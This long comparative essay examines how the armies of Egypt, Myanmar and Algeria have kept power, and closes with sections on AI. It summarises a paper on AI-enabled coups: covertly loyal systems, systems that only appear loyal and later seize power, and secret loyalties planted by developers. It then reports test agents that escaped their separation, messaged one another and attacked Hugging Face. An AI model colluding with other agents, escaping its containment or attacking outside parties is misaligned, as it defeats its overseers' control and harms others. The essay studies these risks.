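The army can also replace a party that displeases it. In January 1995 the FLN's leader, Abdelhamid Mehri, signed a peace platform with the FIS and other opposition parties in Rome, and he lost his post a year later. In 1997 supporters of President Zeroual founded a second loyal party, the National Democratic Rally (RND), which won 156 of 380 seats within months. Battera thinks the army created the RND to punish the FLN. He adds that two parties, each with friends among the officers, keep any one military faction from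 dominating.

### Bouteflika and the intelligence service

Bouteflika announced that he would not be "three-quarters of a president". According to Sayigh and Toronto, two things strengthened him against the generals. He was useful to them because he used his standing abroad to protect them from international prosecution over the civil war, and he had the support of the Department of Intelligence and Security, known by its French initials, DRS.

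Nezzar had created the DRS in 1990 by bringing several agencies together under General Mohamed Mediène, who ran it for 25 years. Its officers belonged to the army, but it kept files on other officers' corruption and wartime conduct, which it could use to push a general into retirement. Battera describes the system under Bouteflika as a *diarchy*, or rule by two powers, in which the DRS usually prevailed over the general staff. The chief of staff, Mohamed Lamari, failed to stop Bouteflika's re-election in 2004 and left his post within months. Ahmed Gaid Salah, an ally of the president, replaced him.

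With a friendly chief of staff, Bouteflika needed Mediène less. In 2013 army security moved from the DRS to the general staff. Bouteflika dismissed Mediène in September 2015, and early in 2016 he dissolved the DRS and put its successor agencies under the presidency.

Bouteflika, a civilian president, had formally broken up the DRS, the most feared part of the security forces. Battera argues that this made the president more dependent on the chief of staff, because no other armed institution could now check the chief of staff's power. Gaid Salah's actions in 2019 support this argument. Roberts had been more hopeful in 2007, when he credited Bouteflika with manoeuvring the senior generals out of politics and thought this might lead to lasting civilian control if it proved permanent.

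### How the army chief removed his own president

Bouteflika suffered a stroke in 2013 and seldom spoke in public afterwards. When he announced in February 2019 that he would seek a fifth term, Algerians began holding huge weekly protests, which they call the Hirak ("movement"). Gaid Salah at first described the protesters as misled, but by 26 March he was asking the Constitutional Council to declare the president unfit. On 2 April he demanded that this happen immediately, and Bouteflika resigned that evening.

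Gaid Salah then went after his rivals. He brought the intelligence agencies back under the army, which Sayigh and Toronto's collection describes as a violation of the constitution. In May he had Mediène, Mediène's successor Bachir Tartag, and the president's brother Saïd arrested on charges of plotting against the state and the army. A military court sentenced each of them to 15 years, though another court later acquitted them. Two former prime ministers and several rich businessmen also went to prison for corruption.

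The protesters wanted a new political system and chanted for "a civilian state, not a military one". Many asked for a transitional government that the army did not control. Gaid Salah refused and insisted on a presidential election under the existing constitution. The authorities had to cancel a vote planned for July because they had no credible candidates, but they held one in December. All five candidates had served in earlier governments or led parties that supported those governments. Gaid Salah died of a heart attack days after the winner, Tebboune, took office, and Saïd Chanegriha took over as army chief.

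These events are the best evidence that the army has had the decisive say in Algeria. Bouteflika held the titles of commander-in-chief and defence minister, had appointed the army chief, Gaid Salah, and had won four elections, but he resigned within a week of Gaid Salah's first public call for his removal. The protests mattered too, because Gaid Salah had supported Bouteflika for years and dropped him only when millions of people were in the streets, though the public could not choose what came next.

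### Tebboune and the generals

Official turnout figures show how few Algerians have taken part in the votes held since then.

| Vote | Turnout | Result |
|---|---|---|
| President, December 2019 | 40% | Tebboune won with 58%. |
| Constitution, November 2020 | 24% | 67% voted in favour. |
| Parliament, June 2021 | 23% | The FLN came first. |
| President, September 2024 | 46% | Tebboune won with 84%. |
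| Parliament, July 2026 | 21% | The FLN came first. |

Even the official 2024 figures are doubtful. The electoral authority first gave Tebboune 95% of the vote, and all three campaigns, including his own, complained that its numbers were inconsistent. The Constitutional Court then lowered his share to 84%.

Turnout in July 2026 was the lowest of any Algerian parliamentary election, and the authorities had barred about a third of the would-be candidates, according to Africanews' *Algeria* (2026). Nearly one in five ballots was invalid, so only about 17% of registered voters inside the country cast a valid vote. The FLN won 91 of 407 seats, the RND 74 and the Future Front 56, according to Xinhua's *Algeria's ruling FLN wins most seats in parliament, final results show* (2026). All three parties support Tebboune's programme, according to Mimouni and Abushamala's *Parties backing Algerian president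 lead parliamentary election results* (2026). Together they hold 221 seats, 17 more than they need for a majority, but none comes close to a majority alone, which would suit an army that wants to prevent the FLN from becoming a rival.

Low turnout has done less damage to the army's own standing. An Arab Center survey in mid-2020, cited in Sayigh and Toronto's collection, found that 87% of Algerians had confidence in the army, more than in any other institution. Some respondents may have hidden their views. The survey also came soon after the army had removed an unpopular president, and confidence in the same survey series had fallen from 81% to 67% between 2014 and 2015. Still, Cook's claim that civilians take the blame for an army's government fits Algeria well.

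The 2020 constitution limits a president to two five-year terms. It also requires the army to defend the country's "vital and strategic interests" and lets the president send troops abroad if two-thirds of each chamber of parliament agree. Sayigh and Toronto's collection predicted that the army would be sent abroad for limited missions, not a major war. In November 2026 Chanegriha defended sending army units to Niger as a strategic choice, according to Le Courrier d'Algérie's *Chengriha revient, depuis Oran, sur l’envoi d’unités de l’ANP au Niger*.

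Chanegriha has had a seat in the government since November 2024, when Tebboune made him minister delegate for defence and kept him as chief of staff. Gaid Salah held both posts under Bouteflika. Because the president is only the nominal defence minister, the general who serves as his delegate runs the ministry that is supposed to supervise him as chief of staff.

A decree that Tebboune signed in mid-2024 also lets serving officers take senior posts in civilian agencies for limited periods. This is a small step towards Egypt's practice. In Battera's comparison, Egypt's officers control much of the bureaucracy and economy directly, whereas Algeria's rely on influence and vetoes. Algeria's army doesn't own a business empire like Egypt's. According to Sayigh and Toronto's collection, its senior officers profit through relatives who win state contracts and through officials who reduce their taxes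 or find them land. The state's oil and gas income pays for the army itself.

It is hard to tell how much of this Tebboune decides. The collection's chapter on Algeria argued in 2021 that he could not pressure the generals and that the army would have to replace him in the medium term. He has since won a second term, so he was either stronger or more useful than the chapter assumed. Africa Intelligence's *Abdelmadjid Tebboune's circle of faithful followers* (2026) describes a president who built a loyal group through complex negotiations with the army chief. He seems to bargain with the army chief rather than take orders from him, and each seems to need the other.

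The evidence of a quarrel between Tebboune and Chanegriha is weak. In December 2025 Tebboune's government announced a "technical" amendment to the constitution and then postponed it. Chanegriha missed the related cabinet meeting. Le360's *Récit d’une grossière dérive* (2026) concludes that Tebboune wants to extend his time in office and that the army wants to stop him. But Le360 is a Moroccan outlet hostile to Algeria's government, and Chanegriha could have missed the meeting for many reasons.

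### Six intelligence chiefs in seven years

The agency responsible for internal security, one of the successors to the DRS, has had six heads since April 2019.

| Head of internal security | In office | What happened to him |
|---|---|---|
| Wassini Bouazza | 2019–2020 | Prison and loss of rank |
| Abdelghani Rachedi | 2020–2022 | Replaced |
| Djamel Kehal Medjdoub | 2022–2024 | Replaced |
| Abdelkader Haddad | 2024–2025 | In military detention in May 2026 |
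| Abdelkader Aït Ouarabi | 2025–2026 | Left after less than a year |
| Mounir Zahi | Since May 2026 | In office |

The first five lasted 17 months on average. Aït Ouarabi had spent five years in a military prison before his appointment, for breaching orders and destroying documents. Asharq Al-Awsat gives two accounts of his departure, that he stepped aside for his deputy and that he fell out with the army's leaders. Turnover has also been quick in army security, where General Noureddine Maâche took over in September 2026 from a man who had been in the post for about nine months, according to Echorouk Online's *Le Général d'Armée Saïd Chanegriha installe le Directeur central de la sécurité* (2026).

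The president signs the decree appointing an officer, and Chanegriha installs him on the president's behalf, as *Changement à la tête de la DGSI* (Algérie360, 2026) reports he did with Zahi. Neither the decree nor the ceremony shows whether Tebboune chose the officer, Chanegriha did, or the two bargained over the choice.

### Does sharing power among officers make successions easier?

Battera compares Algeria with Egypt to explain why some armies handle a change of leader better than others. He argues that *collegiality*, where a recognised group of senior officers makes decisions together, limits the damage of a succession crisis, at least in the short term. Officers who disagree can settle the matter inside the group and keep the army united. Egypt's generals have SCAF for this purpose, while Algeria's had a Revolutionary Council under Boumediene that disappeared in 1979. Since then, Algeria's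 senior officers have shared decisions informally, without fixed members or rules, and rival factions have had to balance power in other ways, such as between the general staff and the DRS. His argument implies that Algeria's successions should be rougher than Egypt's.

The crisis of 1992 partly fits. The generals agreed to remove Bendjedid even without a council, but then disagreed about whether to negotiate with the Islamists or crush them. Roberts dates even a provisional settlement to Zeroual's resignation and Bouteflika's election in 1999. SCAF had no comparable public split between 2011 and 2013. But the two armies also made different choices. Egypt's army let the Islamists take office and overthrew them a year later, when millions of people had turned against them. Algeria's generals intervened between two rounds of an election, and the war that followed would have strained any army,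 even one with a council.

The events of 2019 are harder for Battera to explain. Algeria's army removed a president after six weeks of protests and had an elected successor in place within ten months, with very few deaths. Egypt took more than three years to get from Mubarak to Sisi, with a second coup and hundreds of protesters killed. Battera calls Gaid Salah a strongman, which may be the explanation, since one commander whom the rest of the army obeyed could settle the dispute without a council.

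Egypt, however, treated the officers who lost more gently than Algeria did. When Morsi retired Tantawi in 2012, he gave him a medal and a job as an adviser, while Mediène and Tartag went to a military prison. In Geddes's faction game, a harsh penalty for losers gives officers more reason to fear a quarrel in government, so Algeria's army should be more tempted than Egypt's to return to the barracks. It has not done so, perhaps because a civilian president lets officers control the government without serving in it.

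The turnover among intelligence chiefs supports the stronger objection that a secretive group of officers is unstable. Nobody outside the group knows who belongs to it or how it makes decisions, and even its members may not know when they have lost its support. A security chief whose predecessors are in prison also has a motive to act against his superiors before they act against him.

But so far the instability has affected careers but not the army's hold on power. The generals could replace the internal security chief five times without a revolt, whereas Mediène's 25 years in one job had made him a rival to the general staff. Roberts also points out that the factions make the state's policies incoherent but help it survive by recruiting people with very different interests and opinions into it. Informal rule by a few senior officers seems most dangerous when no faction is clearly the strongest,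 as in the mid-1990s.

The next succession could produce that situation. Tebboune's second term ends in 2029. He and Chanegriha are both 81, so the army may have to replace its president and its commander at about the same time, and it has no agreed procedure for choosing either.

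## Did these techniques keep the armies in power, or did something else?

The claim that the three armies have ruled for decades depends partly on counting across changes of regime and including years of shared government. Geddes and colleagues date the end of the Egyptian dictatorship that began in 1952 to Mubarak's fall in 2011, so by their count Sisi heads a different regime. In Myanmar, the army shared government with an elected party from 2016 to 2021.

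### Leaders, regimes and dominance

In their dataset article, Geddes and colleagues separate a leader's time in office from the life of a regime. A regime lasts as long as the same kind of leadership group makes the main decisions under the same basic rules. On average, dictators lasted about seven years before being ousted, and regimes about twice as long. An army's dominance can outlast both, because it continues as long as the army keeps the decisive say.

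| | Longest-serving leader | Regimes in the dataset | Army's dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Mubarak, 29 years | 1952–2011 | Since 1952, contested in 2012–13 |
| Myanmar | Ne Win, 26 years | 1962–88, and a new one from 1988 | Since 1962, with an elected party in office in 2016–21 |
| Algeria | Bouteflika, 20 years | 1962–92, and a new one from 1992 | Since 1965 at the latest |

The dates for Myanmar and Algeria come from *all_gwf_periods*, a public table drawn from the dataset, which stops at the end of 2010. Other researchers divide these histories differently. *War makes the regime* (Eibl, Hertog and Slater, 2019) treats Myanmar as one military regime of about 46 years. The Center for Systemic Peace's *Egypt* splits the years since 1952 into six periods, one of which begins the day after Mubarak fell. But Egypt's scores were similar in Mubarak's last years (−3) and after the 2013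 coup (−4), on the Center's scale from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic).

Dominance is the right measure for asking why armies keep power, and all three armies have been dominant for more than 60 years. Comparing those 60 years with the 8.8 years that the average military regime lasted would be unfair, because an army can stay dominant after its regime ends. Pakistan's dictatorships of 1958–71, 1977–88 and 1999–2008 all lasted 13 years or less, but Elischer's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* finds that the army still has a key say in who leads the country. If researchers measured every army by its dominance, the three would probably look less exceptional.

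*Previous military rule and democratic survival* (2021) suggests why an army's dominance can outlast its regime. Officers who rule as a group leave behind a more cohesive and hierarchical army than a strongman does, and that army remains organised and politicised under the democracy that follows.

### When an army had to do without

A technique is necessary if an army cannot stay dominant without it, and sufficient if an army that has it always stays dominant. Each of the three armies has at some point lost a technique or had one fail.

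Egypt's army has not had a ruling party since a court dissolved Mubarak's NDP in 2011, so it doesn't need one to dominate. The NDP also failed to keep Mubarak in office. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the generals may have been glad to lose a party they had come to distrust. One could also fairly argue that the loyal parties under Sisi fill a similar role.

Algeria's army stayed in power after losing Bouteflika in 2019, so it didn't need that particular president. We can't tell from this whether it needed a civilian president, because the speaker of the upper house, a civilian, served as interim president until Tebboune, also a civilian, took office. The years from 1965 to 1999 are a better test, because officers held the presidency for most of that time. The army was dominant throughout, so it didn't need a civilian president either.

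Nor did Egypt's generals need a civilian to take the blame in 2011, when they dropped Mubarak, a former air force commander.

In Myanmar, the army's party lost two elections under rules the army had written, and the generals then staged a coup even though the constitution protected their power. So the party and the constitution together were not enough to keep the army in power. They don't seem to have been necessary either. The junta that took power in September 1988 governed for 22 years without a ruling party and, for most of that time, without a constitution, though it had a mass association from 1993. It lasted two and a half times as long as the average military regime while using hardly any of the techniques that are supposed to explain the army's survival.

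A technique can help keep an army in power without being necessary or sufficient. When one failed, these armies usually had another to fall back on, and when that was not enough they used force, as in Algeria in 1992, Egypt in 2013 and Myanmar in 2021.

### Were the armies simply strong to begin with?

If force was the last resort each time, the armies' strength might explain both why they stayed in power and why they could use these techniques. A powerful army can demand ministries, companies and a favourable constitution, but it might have stayed dominant without any of these.

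Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* supports this idea with evidence from many countries. Dictators who fear a coup can either satisfy the army with money and influence or keep it too weak to act. In 157 uprisings between 1945 and 2013, the armies that dictators had strengthened were far more likely to repress the protesters. In 80 transitions to democracy between 1950 and 2010, new democracies that inherited one of the strongest armies had a 40% chance of falling to a coup within ten years, compared with less than 10% for those that inherited one of the weakest.

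However, the measure of strength is crude. The strongest group is armies that received more than 30% of the government's budget. Egypt's is one of the main examples of a strong army, but its official share was only about 6% before Morsi took office. Much of its power must have come from sources outside the official budget, such as land, companies and posts for retired officers. These are also among the techniques in question, so the evidence cannot fully separate an army's strength from the methods it used to build it.

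### Oil, aid and foreign weapons

Money and foreign support could also explain why the armies lasted. One way to check is to look for a country whose officers had the same advantage but lost power anyway. That would show the advantage was not enough by itself, though it may still have helped.

Oil and gas account for 83% of Algeria's exports and nearly half of the government's revenue, according to The North Africa Post's *Algeria risks bleak economic prospects in 2026 as Oil prices slump*. Income like this lets a government pay its soldiers and subsidise food without heavy taxes. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through neighbouring countries, Algeria's government raised public pay and subsidies, and its own protests faded.

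But the army also kept its position when money ran short. Oil prices collapsed in 1986, and by 1994, in the middle of the civil war, Algeria had to reschedule its foreign debt. Prices fell sharply again in 2014, and the army remained dominant even after it lost a president in 2019. Even now, oil and gas revenue doesn't cover the government's spending, and Channel Africa reports a budget deficit of 10.5% of GDP in 2025.

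Venezuela shows that oil was not enough to keep an army in power. The country earned more than 90% of its export income from oil in the 1950s, but the officers who had seized power in 1948 lost it in 1958, and elected civilians governed for the next 40 years.

Egypt has received about $1.3 billion a year in American military aid since 1987, and inflation has reduced the value of that amount by nearly two-thirds. In 2015, the aid added about a fifth to Egypt's own military spending, which was roughly $6.6 billion, or about 2% of GDP.

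American military aid began with the peace treaty of 1979, when officers had already ruled Egypt for 27 years, so it cannot explain how they established themselves. After the 2013 coup, the United States withheld aircraft, tanks and other equipment for about a year and a half, with no visible effect on the army's hold on power. By then Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Kuwait had promised Egypt $12 billion. The aid may help the president more than the army. Sayigh and Toronto note that a president who secures foreign weapons shows his generals that he is useful to them.

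South Korea's military rulers had an even closer alliance with the United States, which kept about 40,000 troops in the country. They still had to concede a direct presidential election in 1987. In 1996 a court convicted two former generals who had been president.

Foreign backing probably matters most in Myanmar. Tom Andrews, the United Nations special rapporteur on the country, reported in 2023 that suppliers in Russia had sent the army $406 million worth of arms and related goods since the coup, and suppliers in China $267 million. China's pressure on the northern rebels may have helped the army even more, because it returned towns the army had been unable to hold. But the army had no such patron when it first consolidated its rule, and from the late 1960s China armed communist rebels fighting the army.

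Syria, where officers seized power in 1963, had similar backing. The Russian air force fought for Bashar al-Assad from 2015, and Russia and China protected him with vetoes at the United Nations. Rebels still overthrew him in December 2024, and the new rulers dissolved his army.

### Prestige, fear and divided opponents

All three armies claim credit for national independence. Algeria's grew out of the liberation war, and Egypt's Free Officers negotiated the departure of British troops. Myanmar's traces itself to a force that Aung San founded in 1941. But he was Suu Kyi's father, so her party could claim his legacy too.

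This prestige probably helped the first generation of officers more than it helps their successors. An Algerian who was 20 at independence is now about 84. Algerians' confidence in the army also fell too sharply between 2014 and 2015 to have rested mainly on a war fought half a century earlier.

Fear of Islamists led civilians to support the coups of 1992 in Algeria and 2013 in Egypt, but it does not explain the armies' earlier decades in power there, and it does not apply to Myanmar. The armies also contributed to this fear by suppressing other opposition groups for years, which helped leave Islamists as the best-organised alternative. Turkey's army could appeal to a similar fear but still lost its position to a party with Islamist roots.

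Myanmar's generals warn that the country could break up. Eibl and colleagues tested whether regional rebellions, in which a region fights for autonomy or independence, help military regimes last. Regimes that began just after such a rebellion survived on average more than six years longer than other military regimes.

The result became less clear once the researchers accounted for income, unrest and other differences. A rebellion during military rule cut the yearly chance of a transition to democracy from 3.3% to about 1.8%, and the effect faded over the next five years. Regimes that began just after a rebellion no longer seemed more durable, but the three cases (Myanmar, Indonesia and Mauritania) were too few for a reliable estimate. In another version of the model, no measure of regional rebellion had a statistically significant effect.

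Long military rule can also cause the wars that officers then use to justify it. Geddes and colleagues report a finding by the political scientist Hanne Fjelde that civil war becomes more likely the longer the military stays in power. Prestige and fear of break-up were not enough to keep Indonesia's army in power. It had fought for independence and faced several separatist movements, but it lost power after 1998.

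Divided oppositions have also helped armies stay in power. In the first round of Egypt's 2012 presidential election, two candidates who had supported the uprising together won 38% of the vote, but neither reached the runoff. That was between the Brotherhood's Morsi and Ahmed Shafik, a former air force commander who had been Mubarak's last prime minister. Sayigh and Toronto argue that the protest movements in Egypt and Algeria lacked the unity to force deeper changes.

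Opponents of military rule in Myanmar were united behind the NLD, which won 83% of the elected seats in 2020, but the army still removed it in a coup. In South Korea, two rival opposition leaders split 55% of the vote in 1987, which let a former general win with 37%, yet the army lost its political role within a few years.

Divisions inside the army may matter more. *To Shoot or Not to Shoot?* (Dorsey and Cruz-del Rosario, 2015) argues that successful transitions need at least one faction of the military to work with civilians. In the Philippines in 1986, rebel officers joined the crowds against President Ferdinand Marcos. The Egyptian army stayed united when it abandoned Mubarak, and it formed no lasting alliance with the protesters.

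### Three armies chosen because they lasted

Because the armies of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria all stayed dominant, it is hard to learn from these cases alone why armies stay dominant. Anything the three have in common might be just as common among armies that lost power.

The fact that all three armies used a technique can be weak evidence that it kept them in power. All three had a ruling party at some point, for example, but about 60% of dictators who seized power by force founded a party or allied themselves with one. If we picked three of these dictators at random, the chance that all of them had a party would be 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%. It is therefore not very surprising that all three armies had one, even if parties do nothing to help an army stay in power.

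Adding more armies that stayed in power would not solve the problem. Elischer lists 11 countries where coups after 1990 led to governments that held multiparty elections under military influence. Nine of these armies had an affiliated party, and only Gambia's had lost its influence when he wrote. The other two, Egypt's and Pakistan's, had no party and kept their influence. The list can't show whether parties help, because Elischer included only armies that had entrenched themselves after a coup. It leaves out Mali's officers, for example, who seized power in 1991 and handed it over in 1992. The list is also out of date, because the leader of Fiji's 2006 coup lost office after an election in 2022.

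A better comparison would start with every army that seized power and follow each one from then on. For each year, researchers would record which techniques the army was using, how much oil income and foreign aid the country received, and whether the army lost its dominance in the following year. They would also need to know how united the army was when it took power. They could then compare armies that used a given technique with armies that had ruled for the same length of time but did not use it.

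Some of the data for this comparison already exists. The dataset's 280 dictatorships include 49 military regimes and 23 that mixed military and personal rule, and researchers could add the other military strongmen. Eibl and colleagues already use yearly records, so their results include juntas that fell quickly as well as those that survived. The main thing missing is a yearly measure of dominance, and Elischer says how to measure military control is still an open question. Even with such a measure, the comparison would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because armies often adopt a technique when they feel threatened.

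### How well does the evidence support each technique?

The evidence is strongest for reserved powers, but only as a way to protect an army from an elected government. The NLD tried to amend Myanmar's constitution in 2020 and failed, which is direct evidence of this protection. There is little evidence that reserved powers can keep an army in power, since the generals resorted to a coup within a year.

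The evidence that ruling parties help keep armies in power is moderate. Military rulers with a party lasted much longer than those without one, but the party may not have been the reason. Egypt's and Myanmar's armies also both stayed dominant for many years without one. Parties probably do more to keep a particular regime in power than to keep an army dominant.

The idea that moving officers into civilian posts keeps armies in power is plausible but largely untested. The posts give officers something to lose if the army withdraws from government, and Egypt has used them for most of the time since the 1950s. But Egypt's presidents may have lasted for another reason. *Regime and Leader Instability Under Two Forms of Military Rule* finds that only regimes in which officers rule as a group are unusually insecure. If so, freedom from other officers' control may have helped Nasser and Mubarak stay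 in power, and retiring from the army may have mattered little.

Some evidence suggests that civilian presidents shield an army from blame, since Algerians still expressed great confidence in the army a year after they had driven out Bouteflika. The evidence that civilian presidents keep an army in power is weak, because Algeria's army was dominant for decades before it began using them regularly. The evidence that military companies keep an army in power is also weak. They may keep Egypt's officers loyal, but Algeria's army has stayed dominant for more than 60 years with smaller business interests.

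## What did these armies need from their own soldiers, and would an AI force need it?

When a constitution, a party or a president failed them, the armies of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria fell back on force, which works only if soldiers obey. Their rulers needed five things within the army. Soldiers had to obey orders to repress civilians. Officers had to be content with their pay and privileges. The ruler had to prevent other officers from staging a coup, and senior officers had to agree on his successor. Finally, the army had to stay united, because in Geddes's game-theoretic model of military factions, even officers who enjoy power would rather return to the barracks than risk losing a fight inside the army.

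### Why soldiers can make demands

The philosopher David Hume wrote in 1741 that a sultan of Egypt could drive his subjects like animals but had to lead his slave soldiers "like men, by their opinion". The political scientist Milan Svolik quotes this at the start of *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (2012).

Svolik argues that dictators have to deter the people they exclude from power. Police can deal with a few dissidents, but only the army can defeat a large, organised and possibly violent opposition. To do so it needs troops, weapons and an organisation of its own, all of which it could also use against the ruler. The army can therefore demand something in return. In Svolik's *Contracting on Violence* (2013), it demands more independence and a say in policy, and threatens to intervene if the government breaks the deal. Egypt's generals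 reportedly made such a demand over food subsidies in 1977.

The model predicts that military intervention is most likely when the public poses a moderate threat to the ruler. If the threat is small, the ruler doesn't need the army and can keep it weak. If it is very large, he gives the army what it wants, so the army has no reason to intervene. When the threat is moderate, he needs the army enough to arm it but hopes to concede less than it asks, and either side may misjudge how far it can push the other. Svolik reports that cross-country data on military intervention support the prediction.

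Relying on police or spies instead doesn't remove the problem. *Preventive Repression* (2018), by Tiberiu Dragu and Adam Przeworski, models rulers who depend on a security agency that can use its position to take political influence from them or enrich itself through corruption. Mubarak's riot police mutinied in 1986, and Algeria's intelligence service became a rival to the general staff.

These demands are dangerous because armies can carry out their threats. Gehlbach, Sonin and Svolik (2016) cite Svolik's count that the military took part in almost half of all leadership changes in dictatorships between 1946 and 2008. But only people who can refuse together have this power, so a general who commands a division can bargain with the ruler, while a private who refuses an order alone can be imprisoned or killed.

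### How Myanmar's army ran short of soldiers

After Myanmar's coup of February 2021, many of its opponents hoped that soldiers would change sides in large numbers. People's Embrace, an organisation founded by defectors, counted roughly 10,000 defections over the first years, about 8,000 of them in 2021, according to Frontier Myanmar. The opposition's National Unity Government, which had a motive to report a high number, claimed that more than 14,000 soldiers and police had defected in two and a half years, according to BNI's *Number of Military defectors on the rise in September*.

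Later counts combine willing and unwilling departures. Another defectors' group recorded nearly 7,000 soldiers who defected, surrendered or were captured between the October 2023 rebel offensive and 2024. BNI's *Over 2,500 POWs, Defectors, and Surrenders Recorded in 2025* covers the following year.

Myanmar's soldiers mostly left one at a time, not in whole units. Frontier Myanmar notes that many analysts think entire units would have to defect before the army collapsed. A battalion commander can demand concessions from the army by threatening to leave with his men, while a soldier who slips away alone weakens the army but has no such leverage.

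The army has also become much smaller on paper. The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, estimated that it had 134,000 troops in 2025, down from 400,000 before the coup, according to *Human‑wave attacks and drones*, a Reuters report carried by DVB. Defections explain only a small part of the difference of 266,000, and the earlier figure was probably too high. USIP's *Myanmar's Military Is Smaller Than Commonly Thought* quotes a deserter whose battalion could not deploy even 70 troops in August 2021, before the heavy fighting began. The army also trained soldiers' wives to defend its bases.

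In February 2024 Myanmar's junta activated a conscription law for men aged 18 to 35 and women aged 18 to 27, who must serve at least two years. DVB's *Nearly 100,000 males 'conscripted' into military since 2024 law enforced* estimates that the first 20 intakes brought in 96,000 men. UA.News' *Document leak* reported in October 2026 that the BBC put the total at about 100,000.

The Myanmar Defense and Security Institute, a research group founded by defectors, counted more than 60,000 recruits in 2025, six times the number in 2020, according to DMG's *Junta conscripted over 60,000 recruits in 2025, report says* (2026). At the institute's rate of about 4,700 conscripts a month, the total by late 2026 would be well above 100,000. All these figures are rough, but if even 50,000 conscripts were still serving, they would make up more than a third of an army of 134,000.

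Many of these recruits obey out of fear. Rebels told Reuters that in a battle in October 2025 soldiers attacked in waves, each man replacing the last one killed, and that commanders seemed to be threatening some of them at gunpoint. Previously, government troops had fled once their losses mounted. BNI's *Junta Shoots Conscripts Who Try to Flee* bases its account of the shootings on soldiers who had joined the Arakan Army. The witnesses in both reports were the army's enemies, but the defence ministry has also admitted abuses in recruitment. On 22 November 2026 it said it had taken legal action against 102 people for extortion and 97 for unauthorised "forcible conscription", according to The Straits Times' *Myanmar says it is battling graft in military draft process*. Dragu and Przeworski describe this kind of corruption.

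Svolik's argument applies to Myanmar's officers but hardly to its conscripts, who are too frightened and scattered to bargain. After the defeats of 2023, the army replaced many commanders who owed their posts to favouritism with more experienced ones, according to a Reuters report carried by DVB. It also let lower-level commanders request air support without senior approval. Both changes probably made the army fight better, but they also gave more power to officers who had not been chosen mainly for their loyalty.

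### How far have drones replaced soldiers in Myanmar?

Myanmar's resistance used drones widely before the army did. *The war from the sky* (2025), by ACLED, which records armed conflict around the world, counts more than 2,100 drone strikes by resistance groups between December 2021 and mid-2025. By then the army had carried out more than 570, which killed at least 191 people, 158 of them civilians. These figures leave out drones used during ground battles.

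ACLED links the interest of Myanmar's army in drones to its shortage of soldiers, low morale and lack of foreign currency for jet fuel. Drones cost less than crewed aircraft, and their operators need less training than pilots. They also make jets and artillery more accurate by finding targets for them. In Bhamo, the army's drones with thermal cameras and night vision greatly slowed a rebel advance.

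But the army's most common tactic in 2025 was still the conventional airstrike, not the drone strike. ACLED counted 1,134 conventional airstrikes between January and May, compared with 640 in the same months of 2024 and 197 in 2023.

The army has not needed fewer soldiers either. It took in more than 60,000 recruits in 2025, while its drone fleet was growing. If machines were replacing infantry on a large scale, recruitment would probably have fallen, though without drones the army might have needed even more recruits. *How Myanmar's War Became the World's Second Biggest Drone Fight* (Arnold 2026) describes drones as critical but names foot soldiers, artillery and airpower as decisive. Drones seem to have made reluctant conscripts more effective, but the army still needs them.

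It is also hard to say how much drones contributed to the army's recovery. The Straits Times' *Myanmar's pro-democracy revolution weakens five years on* attributes much of the recovery to truces that China brokered with two ethnic armies. The New Indian Express' *Once on the back foot, Myanmar's military now looks set to resume*, an Associated Press report, emphasises conscripts and Chinese pressure and doesn't mention drones.

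### How automated are armed forces in late 2026?

No armed force is close to being AI-operated. Russia and Ukraine have gone furthest with drones and use millions of them, as Arnold notes, but people still fly most of them, and both countries still need infantry to take and hold ground. Software does narrower jobs, such as picking out targets in video or keeping a drone on course after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. In Myanmar, people also launch the drones, repair them and decide where to send them. An army that governs a country has to guard towns, search houses and mend trucks under fire, and automation has gone less far in these jobs than in scouting and striking.

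### Could AI replace a ruler's human supporters?

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, published *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar in 2025. The paper argues that AI could free rulers from the dependence that Hume described. Even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems could do their work and were loyal to one person or a small group, those leaders could seize power without human supporters, and could later replace any allies who had helped them.

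The report is mainly about how someone might seize power, while the armies of Egypt, Myanmar and Algeria already have it. But the same argument applies to keeping power, if its premises hold.

Forethought's most demanding assumption is that AI systems become more capable than the best human experts and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. Forethought says this is far beyond the systems of 2025, but that many researchers think AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. It adds that full automation may not be necessary, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

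A few battalions are not enough to govern a hostile country, however. Myanmar's army detained the government in one morning in 2021, but then failed to hold much of the country even with more than 100,000 soldiers. Partial automation could even make coups more likely. If machines replaced the privates but human colonels still commanded them, each colonel would have a force that followed his orders without hesitation, including orders to overthrow the ruler.

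The force would also have to do without human mechanics, drivers and suppliers. Forethought cites a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost about $18 an hour to run and could eventually cost less than $1, but it accepts that they will need significant technical progress to match people at every task. An army with robot mechanics would still depend on foreign suppliers. Myanmar's army, for example, uses drones from China, Russia and Iran. One of the rebel armies that signed a truce said it had run short of ammunition and money, after China put pressure on it and its suppliers.

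For these three countries, the easiest premise to accept is that legal checks would fail. Forethought's examples come mostly from states with working courts and legislatures, where a leader might use a crisis to rush in systems that put his orders first. The armies of Egypt and Myanmar already escape most civilian oversight, so they could largely write the rules for their own AI systems.

The remaining premise is that the systems would be reliably loyal. Forethought argues that leaders have strong reasons to demand loyalty, and that armies might train a system to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. This explains why a ruler would want a loyal system, but it doesn't show that a developer could build one. Forethought allows that a ruler might stage a successful coup with systems that only appeared loyal, and that those systems might later take power themselves.

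A system might also be secretly loyal to someone else, such as the head of the company that built it. According to Forethought, secretly building such a loyalty into a prominent system would have been very difficult in 2025 but would become easier as AI took over AI development. If a ruler could not build his own systems, the supplier would then have the power that Svolik attributes to the army. It would control the only force able to protect him and could demand concessions in return.

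### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 gives some evidence about whether AI systems stay within their instructions and how readily they act together. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. It intended to keep the agents apart, but some found a way to exchange messages and then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

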